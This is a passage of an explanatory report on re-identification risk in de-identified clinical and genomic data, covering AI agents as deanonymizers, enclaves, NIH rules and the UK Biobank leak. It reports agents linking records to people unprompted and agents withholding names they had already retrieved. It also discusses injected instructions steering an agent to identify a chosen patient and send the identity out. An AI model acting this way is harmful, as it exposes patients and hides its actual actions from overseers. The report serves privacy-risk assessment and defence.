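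The model did better than chance on all six and got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also measured how well it predicted the borough using AUC, a score where guessing gets 50 and perfect prediction gets 100. The model scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified note and 83 from the original note. Removing identifiers therefore only slightly reduced the model's ability to predict where patients live. Some of the remaining signal may have come from identifiers that Philter missed, as such tools often do, but the result for diagnosis alone suggests that the medical content contributes too.

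Jiang and colleagues then estimated how often these predictions would lead to the right patient. They imagined an attacker who looks up the predicted facts in a patient database and picks one of the matching patients at random. The probability of success is

P(the matching group includes the patient) × 1/(size of the group).

At the settings that worked best, the success rate was 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. An attacker who always guessed the most common value for each fact would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time, or about 1 in 11,000.

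The 0.34% is a calculated probability, and the researchers did not identify any actual patients. The calculation assumes that the attacker has a database of the complete patient population and a supply of similar notes labeled with the correct answers. An outsider would rarely have these, so the estimate could be too high for a stranger with no database. The six facts are coarse, with only 5,760 possible combinations, so if the database held all 170,283 patients, about 30 of them on average would share each combination. Jiang and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because an agent could use social media and web searches to narrow the group further. The estimate could therefore be too low for a capable agent with good outside information.

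Their figure is also an average over all patients, and an attacker doesn't have to guess about everyone. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using real chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. In its scenario, a hospital publishes the X-rays but restricts the reports, and an attacker has separately obtained reports from the same patients. Across eight public models and three datasets, the best model matched only 0.40% of images to the right report.

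The same model got 68% of its 100 most confident matches right when it compared only patients of the same sex and age group who had the same type of X-ray. Random guessing among those patients would have been right about 4% of the time. The model's rate fell to 37% when the researchers added every report in the dataset to the candidates, and to 41% when 5% of the recorded attributes were wrong. None of the matches produced a name. A hospital that measured only the average rate, 0.40%, might have thought the release safe.

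Wang and colleagues' study of emergency patients shows how details spread over many messages combine. Suppose a registry holds 200,000 patients and each of three messages fits 1% of them, or 2,000 people. If the facts were unrelated, two messages together would leave about 20 patients, and the third would usually leave only the right one. Several real messages may mention the same age or illness, so the group usually shrinks more slowly.

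To measure this, Wang and colleagues took patients who had visited the emergency department 3 to 10 times and counted how many registry patients matched each visit alone, then how many matched all of a patient's visits together. The table shows the share of cases in which ten or fewer registry patients matched.

| How the agent handled privacy | Local model | One visit | All visits together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
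| Instructions to protect privacy | Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 92% |
| Instructions to protect privacy | Granite 4.2 8B | 74% | 99% |
| Rewriting each message before sending it | Gemma 4 12B | 1% | 8% |
| Rewriting each message before sending it | Granite 4.2 8B | 42% | 91% |
| Training that penalised identifying messages | Both | 0% | 0% |

The agent was instructed to give age ranges and describe vital signs in words. Even so, with Gemma, the combined details from a typical patient's visits matched only that patient. Using software to rewrite the messages worked well for single visits with Gemma, but some patients could still be identified from their combined visits because the software handled each message separately.

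As before, these figures are for a recipient who can search the whole registry. For the last column, the recipient must also know which messages concern the same patient. An outside company that keeps the messages may be able to work this out. The records were real and de-identified, and Wang and colleagues didn't try to identify the patients.

### What agents can do with other people's data

None of those studies tested an agent that could search the web for a patient's identity. Researchers have tested agents on other kinds of data, starting with the older re-identification cases. Ko and colleagues took random groups of 1,000 people from the Netflix data and gave an agent a few of one person's ratings, with some scores and dates altered. The agent could write and run code but had no web access, and it received general instructions instead of a purpose-built program.

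With eight ratings, the agents and Narayanan and Shmatikov's program all found the right record at least 97% of the time. With only two, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the program. This comparison slightly favors the agent, because Ko and colleagues shifted the dates by up to 21 days but that version of the program tolerated differences of only 14. A version that tolerated 21 days succeeded 60.2% of the time. An agent running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, no better than the program. The GPT-5 result matters mainly because the agent needed no specialist to design the method. The test was much easier than searching the open web, since the group of 1,000 always included the right person.

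Ko and colleagues gave a web-enabled agent 40 histories from the search logs that AOL released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. People search for their symptoms, so naming the person behind a search history can reveal an illness even though the history is not a patient record.

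Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, an agent matched 6 to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the scientists had agreed to the release of their full transcripts and that it had removed details only as a courtesy. Patients whose de-identified records researchers use have often not agreed to the release of their full records.

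Because nobody outside Anthropic can check such matches against the right answers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 synthetic interviews for which they knew the answers. The interviews were based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, a language model wrote an invented interview about work, using facts from those pages but leaving out names. The five best of 15 model setups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Even without web search, three open models identified 15% to 28% using what they had learned in training.

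Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of the interviews. Software that masks names, places and similar items lowered the average re-identification success rate from 75% to 62%, but at least one of 12 setups still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The identifying detail was usually an ordinary description, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time, which the software does not mask. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, but false details in a clinical note could ruin the research.

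Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews only from those that at least one setup had already solved, and everyone in them had put personal information online. The 85.3% is therefore not an estimate of the risk to the public, let alone to patients, who typically have no web page describing their treatment. The result is more relevant to the few who do, such as people who write about their illness or whose treatment made the news.

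Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model did not choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. With a patient's record, that mistake would link an illness to someone who may never have had it.

### The dispute over real-world risk

Some researchers think the danger in practice is low. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) notes that few attacks on health data have been publicised, that none of the six in El Emam's review involved clinical text, and that researchers carried out most of them to prove a point. It also argues that matching is difficult when a hospital controls who can use the data and prevents those users from bringing in other sources. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, similarly considers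 Sweeney's work important but not an indictment of de-identification.

The recent experiments partly support them. Each one that reported a high success rate gave the attacker unusually good outside information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues supplied reports from the same patients, Wang and colleagues supplied an entire registry, and Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves online. Real outside information has gaps and errors, and even a few errors sharply reduced the success rate for X-rays.

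The count of past attacks is weaker evidence. El Emam and colleagues searched for studies published before the end of October 2010, when matching records took an expert and a lot of time. They describe the overall risk as depending on two things:

P(re-identification) = P(someone tries) × P(success if they try).

Contracts that forbid re-identification make attempts less likely, and so does a low chance of success, because people seldom bother with work that will probably fail. Agents weaken the second deterrent by making failed attempts cheap. At Li's price, trying to re-identify all 1,200 patients in the cancer group would cost at most $600, so an attacker might consider it worthwhile even if nearly every attempt failed.

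A contract also does not stop a stranger who receives the table through a leak. Gaps in auxiliary data may close over time. Li notes that more of the scientists could become identifiable as their papers come out, and the same could happen to a patient whose family publishes an obituary.

Most patients in a table that meets Safe Harbor therefore probably face a low risk of being named by a stranger, because no public source lists their diagnosis and treatment. The risk is likely much higher for patients with rare conditions or public stories, such as the man with the tumour in the earlier example, so a single average can't describe both groups. The evidence doesn't yet include a test of current agents, with web search, on real de-identified records whose true identities the testers know. Lison and Anderson note that such tests are difficult with genuinely private data. A hospital would also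 have to let an agent try to identify its own patients.

### Linkage without an attacker

Contracts that forbid re-identification attempts are aimed at people who make them deliberately. Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent would link records without being asked. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two small synthetic tables, each describing ten people. Exactly one person appears in both, and neither table includes a direct identifier. In one version of the task, the user asks an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In the others, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, or to find one particular person.

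The table shows how often each model identified the person who appeared in both, averaged over three kinds of data. The figures in brackets are for the same models when told to protect privacy.

| Model | Ordinary question | Find anyone in both tables | Find a particular person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 40% (5%) | 48% (7%) | 72% (20%) |
| GPT-5 | 13% (0%) | 85% (0%) | 85% (2%) |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% (7%) | 92% (7%) | 98% (3%) |

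For two of the three kinds of data, Claude 4.5 made the link in 16 of 20 cases after an ordinary question. GPT-5 did so in 0 to 5 of 20, depending on the kind of data. The people in the tables are invented, and they are not patients. Ko and colleagues also designed every task to need both tables, so an agent that matched the records may have been doing the analysis properly.

That is a fair defence of the agent, but medical researchers may also have legitimate reasons to match records, such as linking hospital records to a cancer registry to study survival. An agent that is good at this could also make a match like the one in the earlier newspaper example, and the researchers might never find out.

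An injected instruction would make such a link more likely, but the size of the increase depends on the model. A direct request raised GPT-5's rate from 13% to 85%, while Claude 4.5 had less room to rise. Suppose that a model with GPT-5's rates follows an injected instruction 2% of the time. Even if every task contained one, the overall rate would be

0.98 × 13% + 0.02 × 85% ≈ 14%,

and nearly all of the links would come from ordinary work. If the model followed half of the instructions, the rate would be 49%. For a task that doesn't require matching records, the rate without an instruction may be close to zero, and the instruction could then account for almost all of the risk. These are rough illustrations, because the requests in InferLink came from the user and nobody has measured how often agents obey the same request in a planted document.

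When an agent identifies a patient by accident, the name probably stays in its working notes or reaches the research group. With an injected instruction, an attacker could choose which patient to look for and have the agent send that person's identity outside the group.

A filter that detects injected text would not stop an agent from linking records during ordinary work. The privacy instruction in InferLink considerably reduced this linking, but it also lowered task completion. Claude 4.5's completion rate fell from 97% to 92% for ordinary questions and from 99% to 45% when the user asked about a particular person. A research group with a legitimate need to match records might find such an agent hard to use.

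Instructing agents not to identify people can also keep names out of their answers without stopping them from finding the names. When Wen and Li gave their agents this instruction, the average success rate for identifying people fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named anyone under this instruction, but it retrieved the person's name in 62% of interviews. In 58% of the cases where agents withheld a name, they still described distinguishing details, such as an employer or a field of research, that a reader could use to find it. Checking only the answers would miss the names that agents had retrieved, just as it would miss the silent accesses that Lee, Banerjee and Lee measured.

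## Why genomic data are hard to make anonymous

DNA is easier to trace to a named person than most de-identified patient records are. No public source lists most patients' diagnosis and treatment, but millions of people have taken consumer DNA tests, and some of the resulting databases let members of the public search for relatives. Research collections are growing too. *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released health data on 747,000 people along with 535,000 genomes in July 2026.

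### What sets a genome apart

A small part of a genome is enough to single someone out. Suppose that one place in the genome has two equally common versions. Everyone inherits two copies, so a quarter of people have two copies of one version, a quarter have two of the other, and half have one of each. The probability that two unrelated people match at that place is

(1/4)² + (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 0.375.

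If 30 such places vary independently, the probability of a match at all of them is 0.375³⁰, or about 1 in 6 trillion. The world has about 8 billion people, so probably only an identical twin would share the full set. Most variants are less evenly split and therefore less informative, but studies often measure hundreds of thousands of them.

Measures such as k-anonymity are of little use for genomic data because almost every patient has a unique set of variants. A hospital can replace an age with a ten-year band, but if it blurred the variants until several patients looked alike, researchers would lose most of the information they needed.

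Patients can't change their genomes. A hospital can issue a new record number after a leak, and a postcode goes out of date when the patient moves, but someone who obtains a genome today could still match it to its owner in 40 years. By then it may reveal more, because researchers keep finding links between genetic variants and diseases.

*A community effort to protect genomic data sharing, collaboration and outsourcing* points out that a leak can also affect people who never joined the study, because relatives share part of their genomes. A child has half of each parent's DNA, and first cousins share about an eighth. Even a small dataset can include more distant relatives. *Cryptic Distant Relatives Are Common in Both Isolated and Cosmopolitan Genetic Samples* examined customers of the testing company 23andMe and found that, in a sample of 300 people of European ancestry, 70% probably had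 at least one distant cousin among the other customers. Many of these cousins are too distant to help identify someone, but closer cousins can.

A genome may also reveal a raised risk of disease before symptoms appear. US law bars health insurers from refusing cover or charging more because of a genetic variant, but Dusheck (2015) notes that the law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

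### How researchers share genomic data

Researchers normally have to apply for access to individual-level data, which list each person's variants. But researchers often publish summary frequencies, which give the share of a group's DNA copies that carry a particular variant. For example, a study might report that a variant appears in 12% of copies among patients and 9% among healthy people.

A lookup service, or beacon, reveals even less per query. A researcher asks whether anyone in a dataset has a particular variant, and the service answers yes or no. Someone studying a rare disease can use it to find datasets worth requesting access to.

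Neither summary frequencies nor yes-or-no answers include a row for each person, and geneticists long assumed that they concealed who had taken part.

### Detecting that someone took part in a study

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data are in a dataset. The attacker normally already has the target's genome, perhaps from a leaked file, and wants to learn something else about them. If everyone in the dataset has lung cancer, membership reveals the diagnosis.

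Suppose a hospital publishes variant frequencies for 200 patients. Each patient contributes 2 of the 400 copies at each place in the genome, so one patient can change a frequency by at most half a percentage point. Chance differences between groups of patients are often larger than that, so a single frequency provides almost no evidence about whether a particular woman took part. But if she did, her DNA pulled every frequency slightly towards her own variants. Across hundreds of thousands of frequencies, these shifts can add up to strong evidence that she took part.

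Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this with physical DNA in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. Their main interest was forensics, where police may want to know whether a mixture of many people's DNA includes a suspect's. They made eight kinds of mixture from known donors. Six of the mixtures contained DNA from 41 to 231 people. The researchers tested people who were in these six and people who weren't, and made no mistakes, even when a person had contributed well under 1% of the DNA. Simulations based on 1,423 people suggested that 50,000 variants would be enough to detect one person among 1,000.

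The method requires the target's genome and a comparison group whose ancestry is similar to that of the people in the mixture. Homer and colleagues had a well-matched group because they took it from the same research collection as the people they tried to detect. Someone working with a published study might not have one. In the mixtures of two people, the method also flagged close relatives of the donors, so a positive result could mean that the target's parent or child took part instead of the target.

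A 2009 critique, *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, objected that Homer and colleagues had run simulations without working out the statistical properties of their test. It also reports that NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded to the Homer paper by restricting access to summary frequencies. NIH now seems less worried, as its December 2025 draft policy gives summary results as an example of data that typically shouldn't need access controls (NIH, 2025).

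The risk depends on how many frequencies a group publishes and how many people the frequencies cover. An agent's report with ten frequencies from 1,200 patients reveals almost nothing about who took part. If the agent also attaches a file of half a million frequencies for a subgroup of 60, the risk is much higher, and a reviewer who reads only the report might not notice the file.

### Lookup services

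In 2015, Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante of Stanford University showed that yes-or-no answers can also reveal membership. According to Dusheck, they calculated that about 5,000 queries could detect a person, or a relative, in a beacon with 1,000 genomes. One beacon they examined held data from the Simons Simplex Collection, a set of families that each have one child with autism, so a match would reveal that the person or a family member has autism. They estimated that detection in that beacon would take nearly 35,000 queries, according to The Transmitter's *Some genetic repositories may put private details at risk*. An ordinary program could easily send thousands of queries, so this risk doesn't depend on AI agents.

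The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which runs the beacon project, welcomed the research but considered the scenario exceptional. Its paper *Beacon Project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing* argues that someone who already has a person's genome usually learns little more from a beacon. That was a reasonable reply in 2015, but the assumption behind it has weakened as more people have their DNA tested. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Some beacons also report frequencies, and *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, published in 2025, found that these can expose parts of people's genomes as well as their membership in the dataset.

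GA4GH proposed pooling datasets, approving users, and tracking how much information each user had received. *Addressing Beacon Re-Identification Attacks* tested such tracking alongside two ways of obscuring rare variants. In *The Portuguese Beacon*, Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) judge that obscuring rare variants makes membership inference harder, but only a per-user limit prevents it.

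Oliveira and colleagues built such a limit into Portugal's beacon. Users without permission to see a dataset can learn only a certain amount about each person in it. Once a query would exceed that amount, the beacon answers as if the person weren't there. The researchers simulated attacks on 100 people in a synthetic dataset, and the beacon hid the target after an average of 20 queries. The live service has a stricter limit than the one tested.

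They also simulated researchers with no interest in identifying anyone, who asked about randomly chosen variants.

| People in the dataset | Average queries before the beacon hid someone | Researchers affected on their first query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

The limit therefore works well for large datasets but makes small ones hard to find, especially for researchers looking for rare variants. It also applies to each account separately, so several people working together might get around it. Oliveira and colleagues keep the exact limit secret to make that harder.

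An agent using a researcher's account would share that researcher's query limit. It could reach the limit during ordinary work and then treat a false "no" as a finding. Groups that let agents query such a service should check important negative answers another way.

### From an unnamed genome to a name

Membership inference starts with a known person, but researchers have also started with an unnamed genome and identified the person it came from. In *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference* (2013), Gymrek and colleagues traced several participants in public sequencing projects using only free online sources. Many men inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their father. Genealogy databases listed surnames next to features of the Y chromosome, so researchers could infer a likely surname from an unnamed man's DNA. They then combined the surname with details such as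 age and state to identify him.

Samani, Elliot and Brass (2017), in *Challenges in Genomic Privacy*, considered these experiments somewhat ad hoc and calculated the risk for men in Britain. The two databases in the original study together had about 135,000 records and 39,000 surnames. In the British model, the chance of identifying a man from his genome alone was at most 0.005% with a database of 1,000 records and at most about 1.7% with 500,000. A common surname such as Smith, shared by more than 600,000 people in the UK, is easy to recover but narrows the search very little. A rare surname narrows it a lot but is less likely to be in the database.

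Samani and colleagues assumed that every surname had its own Y-chromosome pattern, ignoring adoption, name changes and errors. This makes their figures too high. But they also assumed that the searcher would pick at random among all the men with the surname, which they admit nobody would do. Knowing the man's age and especially his location could greatly increase the risk. Medical records usually include an age and often a region, so the 1.7% would be a poor estimate for a genome with a patient record attached.

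Surnames can help identify only men, but a search for relatives in a genealogy database can help identify anyone. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) studied 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents.

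That 60% is the chance of finding a relative, and the searcher must then work through family trees to identify the person. Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* reports an estimate that family trees and basic demographic details could narrow the search to one or two people. It also reports that a database of about 3 million people could expose almost any American of European descent. Erlich was then chief science officer of MyHeritage, whose database the researchers analysed, though the finding reflected poorly on genealogy sites. Erlich and colleagues also showed that the technique could identify participants in a public sequencing project, so it threatens the anonymity of research data as well as that of criminal suspects.

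One proposal is for genealogy sites to accept a DNA file only if it has a valid code, which would stop people from searching with someone else's DNA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *So many people have had their DNA sequenced* (2018), police could still search for suspects under this system. The system would depend on sites agreeing to use it, since people could still search with someone else's DNA on a single large site that accepted any file.

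None of these studies used an AI agent, so they don't show how often an agent would leak genomic data or identify someone from it. Agents would probably help most with building the family trees, which mostly means finding public records and deciding which refer to the same person. The experiments on interviews and search histories suggest that agents are already fairly good at this. But an agent can't search a genealogy database for an unnamed patient's relatives without the patient's DNA file and a site that accepts it.

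An agent can also reveal genetic information without trying to identify anyone. The agent that Corpas and colleagues describe checks a patient's variants against public databases. Whoever runs an outside database could see those queries, and a few rare variants in one session might match only one patient. A hospital can avoid this by querying a local copy of the database.

### NIH rules and outside models

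NIH keeps much of the individual-level genomic data from its research under controlled access. Researchers apply to use the data, name everyone who will handle it, and sign an agreement not to pass it on. Since January 25, 2025, they have also had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information (University of Delaware, *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, 2025).

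NIH's March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, applies the agreement to language models. Entering controlled-access data into a public AI tool breaks the agreement, even if the data contain no names and nobody misuses them. An agent that runs on such a tool would therefore break the agreement as soon as it read the data, even without an injected instruction.

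The safest way to use an agent is to run its model on computers that already meet NIH's requirements. The notice doesn't say whether a private service under contract counts as a public tool, but the agreement forbids giving the data to anyone not named in the application without NIH's written approval. A group should therefore get that approval before using an outside company's model.

Researchers may train a generative model on controlled-access genomic data if NIH approves, but NIH treats the model as a product of the data because it might disclose them. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete it when the project closes. A group that fine-tuned its agent on these data could not publish the model. NIH said these limits would apply until it issued further guidance. In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing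 and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* asked for advice on preventing such leaks.

NIH has separate terms for developers, who build software for the data rather than study the data. The latest version, *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), forbids developers from identifying participants or generating information that would let someone else identify them. If a developer's agent matched a genome to a named person and wrote the name in its working notes, it could break these terms even if the notes stayed inside the organization. Developers must report a data breach or a suspected violation within 24 hours of identifying it.

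The draft policy of December 2025 would extend access controls to human genomic data from all NIH-supported research, regardless of the number of participants. Researchers could share the data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. De-identification alone would not be enough. The comment period closed on March 18, 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). No final version appears to have followed.

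### The bulk data rule

The US Justice Department also restricts the transfer of genomic data, but for national security reasons. Its 2025 rule is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, and from certain people and companies connected with them. According to NIH's draft, the rule lists specific types of data and sets thresholds for them. The draft uses the rule's definitions of genomic data, which cover even part of a person's genetic sequence or the result of a single genetic test.

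NIH has changed its own policies to be consistent with the rule. In April 2025, it barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories. In September, NIH (2025) set security standards for those repositories.

A US hospital that wants to send many patients' genomic records to an outside model has to find out who runs the service and who can open the data, including staff and subcontractors abroad. The country where the developer trained the model matters less. If the hospital downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer receives no patient data. But if the hospital uses the same developer's online service, every record the agent reads may go to a company in a country of concern.

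## Data enclaves and checks on what leaves them

Running a model on the hospital's own computers keeps patient records away from the model's developer, but an agent could still email the records to someone or copy them into a report. A data enclave, which UK researchers usually call a trusted research environment, restricts those routes too. It is a controlled computing environment where approved researchers analyse data they cannot take out, and staff normally review results before releasing them.

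### The Five Safes

Many enclaves base their rules on the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. SACRO, a UK project that partly automates the review of results, defines the five parts in SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023):

- Safe people: researchers have training and accreditation.
- Safe projects: the research is ethical and clearly benefits the public.
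- Safe settings: the enclave controls and secures the places and computers that researchers use.
- Safe data: researchers can open only pseudonymised data.
- Safe outputs: staff check all results to make sure that nobody can identify a patient from them.

The parts are meant to compensate for one another. Pseudonymised rows may contain enough quasi-identifiers to single someone out, but that risk can be acceptable in an enclave if the researchers have agreed not to look for anyone and can't take the rows away. According to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, the UK Department of Health and Social Care's July 2026 guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, also focuses on the Five Safes.

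Of the five parts, "safe people" fits agents worst. An enclave can train researchers and ban those who break the rules, but an agent would normally work through a researcher's account, and the researcher's training doesn't stop the agent from following a planted instruction. Enclaves that allow agents therefore have to rely more on the other four parts.

### How a project moves through an enclave

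Suppose the cancer group's hospital moves its table of 1,200 patients into an enclave, and the group wants to compare survival after two treatments. The group first applies for approval, stating its question, the data it needs and who will do the work. If the enclave approves, staff load only the columns the study requires.

The researchers then log in and analyse the rows with software the enclave provides. They have no internet access and can't copy files to their own computers. When they want to publish a table, they submit it with the number of patients behind each figure. Two staff members typically check it and may release it, ask for changes or refuse. SACRO estimates that checking one output should take minutes, but some enclaves receive so many requests that clearance can take ten days.

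In this design, researchers can see individual records. With OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing NHS records in England, researchers instead develop their code on dummy data and submit it, and the service runs it on the real records where they are stored. The researchers see only the summary results, which are checked before release.

An agent that wrote code for OpenSAFELY would never read a patient's record, so it could not repeat the details or follow an instruction hidden in a clinical note. Its code could still produce a table about a single patient, so the results need checking. The disadvantage is that researchers can't look through individual records to find out why a result seems odd.

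### What output checkers look for

Small counts are the most obvious problem. If a table shows that two patients over 80 had a particular side effect, a reader who knows one of them may be able to work out something private. Enclaves therefore hide counts below a minimum, such as 10 patients, a practice called small-cell suppression.

Hiding a small count isn't enough if the reader can calculate it. If a table shows that 20 of 35 patients improved and 12 stayed the same, but hides the number who got worse, the reader can subtract to find that 3 did. UK Biobank (2026), which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, advises researchers to leave hidden counts out of the totals as well.

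Differencing is harder to spot because it involves two tables that are each safe alone. For example, a group might publish results for all 25 patients who had an operation, and later for the 24 who were under 85.

| Patients included | Cancer returned | Cancer did not return | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ages | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Under 85 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

Every count is at least 10, so both tables meet the minimum. But subtracting the second row from the first leaves one patient, aged 85 or over, whose cancer returned. Anyone who knows an 86-year-old man who had the operation can now tell that his cancer returned.

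Averages can reveal a patient's data in the same way. If the average hospital stay was 8.0 days for the 25 patients and 7.5 days for the 24, the oldest patient stayed for

25 × 8.0 − 24 × 7.5 = 20 days.

Each average could be off by 0.05 days because of rounding, so the true answer is between about 17.5 and 22.5 days. If the group had rounded the averages to whole days, the error could be as large as 24.5 days, and the calculation would reveal very little.

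Rounding can protect counts too. UK Biobank recommends rounding small numbers to a multiple of at least five and calculating totals from the rounded figures. Rounded to the nearest five, both rows of the table become 10, 15 and 25, and the difference disappears. However, rounding doesn't always hide the difference. If the cancer had returned in 13 patients of all ages and 12 of those under 85, the rounded counts would be 15 and 10. A reader who knew that the two groups differed by one patient could still tell that this patient's cancer had returned. Differential privacy adds random noise to give a more formal guarantee.

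To catch differencing, a checker has to compare each new table with the ones already released, including those from other projects that used the same patients. The number of pairs among n tables is

n(n − 1)/2,

which is 45 for 10 tables and 19,900 for 200. When SACRO asked enclave staff about requests for exceptions to their usual rules, the most common reasons were small numbers and differencing.

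### Automating the checks

*SACRO*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes software that handles the routine part of this work. Researchers add a prefix to the commands in their usual statistical tools, and the software applies the enclave's rules to common types of result. It gives staff an initial risk assessment of each output, and they decide whether to release it.

The project's consensus statement calls outputs the least risky of the Five Safes, but it opposes removing people from the process because the risk of an output can depend on its context. It also recommends that enclaves track how often people and software each make mistakes. If software handled the easy cases, an enclave could use fewer checkers for low-risk outputs and spend more time on the difficult ones.

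SACRO's checks are fixed rules that a person can read, and the project doesn't class them as AI. Text planted in an agent's files therefore can't sway them, though it might sway a language model reviewing the same files.

### When the output is a trained model

Instead of a table, a researcher may want to take out a model trained on the patient data. Minimum counts are little help here, because a model can contain the data in a form that a checker can't easily read. Some models store examples from the training data and compare each new patient with them, so exporting such a model may also export patients' rows. Language models can memorise fragments of clinical notes.

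*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RELEASE-AI, a framework for handling these risks. It divides a project into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. It assigns each of its 28 recommendations to a role, such as researcher or enclave operator, and ranks it as something that person must, should or could do. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could cause, so a low-risk model needs less scrutiny.

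An earlier summary of the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), sorts models by the type of output they produce instead of by the algorithm that trained them. If a model stores examples, the researchers can anonymise the training data, or the enclave can keep the model and let trusted users query it through a controlled system. For many other models, testers cannot determine the risk from the design, so they have to simulate attacks such as membership inference.

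SACRO-ML is a set of tools for such tests. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) recommends also assessing large models before training, so that researchers don't spend time and money on a model they probably won't be able to release. A model that passes has resisted the attacks in the test, but a better attack might still succeed.

Enclaves can sometimes avoid exporting the model. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes how Dementias Platform UK hosts models securely so that outside researchers can test them without receiving the patient data. Methods for assessing language models trained on clinical notes are less mature. DARE UK's *TransPECT* is a 12-month project to develop tools for judging whether such models can safely leave an enclave. If a research group fine-tuned its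 agent on notes inside an enclave, the agent would also be an output that needed this kind of assessment.

### How UK Biobank data left its platform

In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer de-identified records, one of which advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

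In two of the cases, the hospitals responsible reported that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export data. UK Biobank could not independently verify these reports, and one listing remains partly unexplained.

UK Biobank required most researchers to work on a secure platform, and since 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of the original data files. But researchers could still take out files of results, and neither staff nor software checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, but it interpreted "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications, and the data could have left the platform before a paper appeared.

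The campaign group medConfidential, in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, called UK Biobank's review of the breach neither comprehensive nor forensic. The admission about output checks is still credible, since it reflects badly on UK Biobank. A tender notice published two months before the breach, UK Biobank's *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), also shows that the organisation had not yet built the check.

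UK Biobank says that people exported the data and does not mention an AI agent. An agent with a researcher's account could have done the same, by mistake or by following an injected instruction, and the platform would not have stopped it.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that they would be unable to download results when it first reopened. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and UK Biobank aimed to have an automated check by early 2027. Caixin reported in November that UK Biobank would also vet researchers and institutions more strictly (*闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). The platform was reopening in stages by December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

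### Rules on AI inside enclaves

Enclaves have different rules on AI, and some rule out research agents. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, doesn't support large language models or other generative AI, nor does it support much older techniques such as random forests. Researchers can't use these methods without exceptional permission, even if they don't plan to release the results. The reasons for the policy include computing costs, privacy risks and the difficulty of checking the outputs.

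OpenSAFELY's list applies to code that runs on the service. It doesn't mention researchers who use an agent on their own computers to write ordinary statistical code, which may be the easiest way to use an agent with such a system.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs an enclave for data from long-term studies of volunteers. Under its policy, updated in May 2026, researchers may use AI methods with approval, but they can't bring in any pre-trained model or take any model out. This effectively excludes research agents, which depend on a pre-trained language model. UK LLC calls the policy cautious and expects to relax it as understanding of the risks improves.

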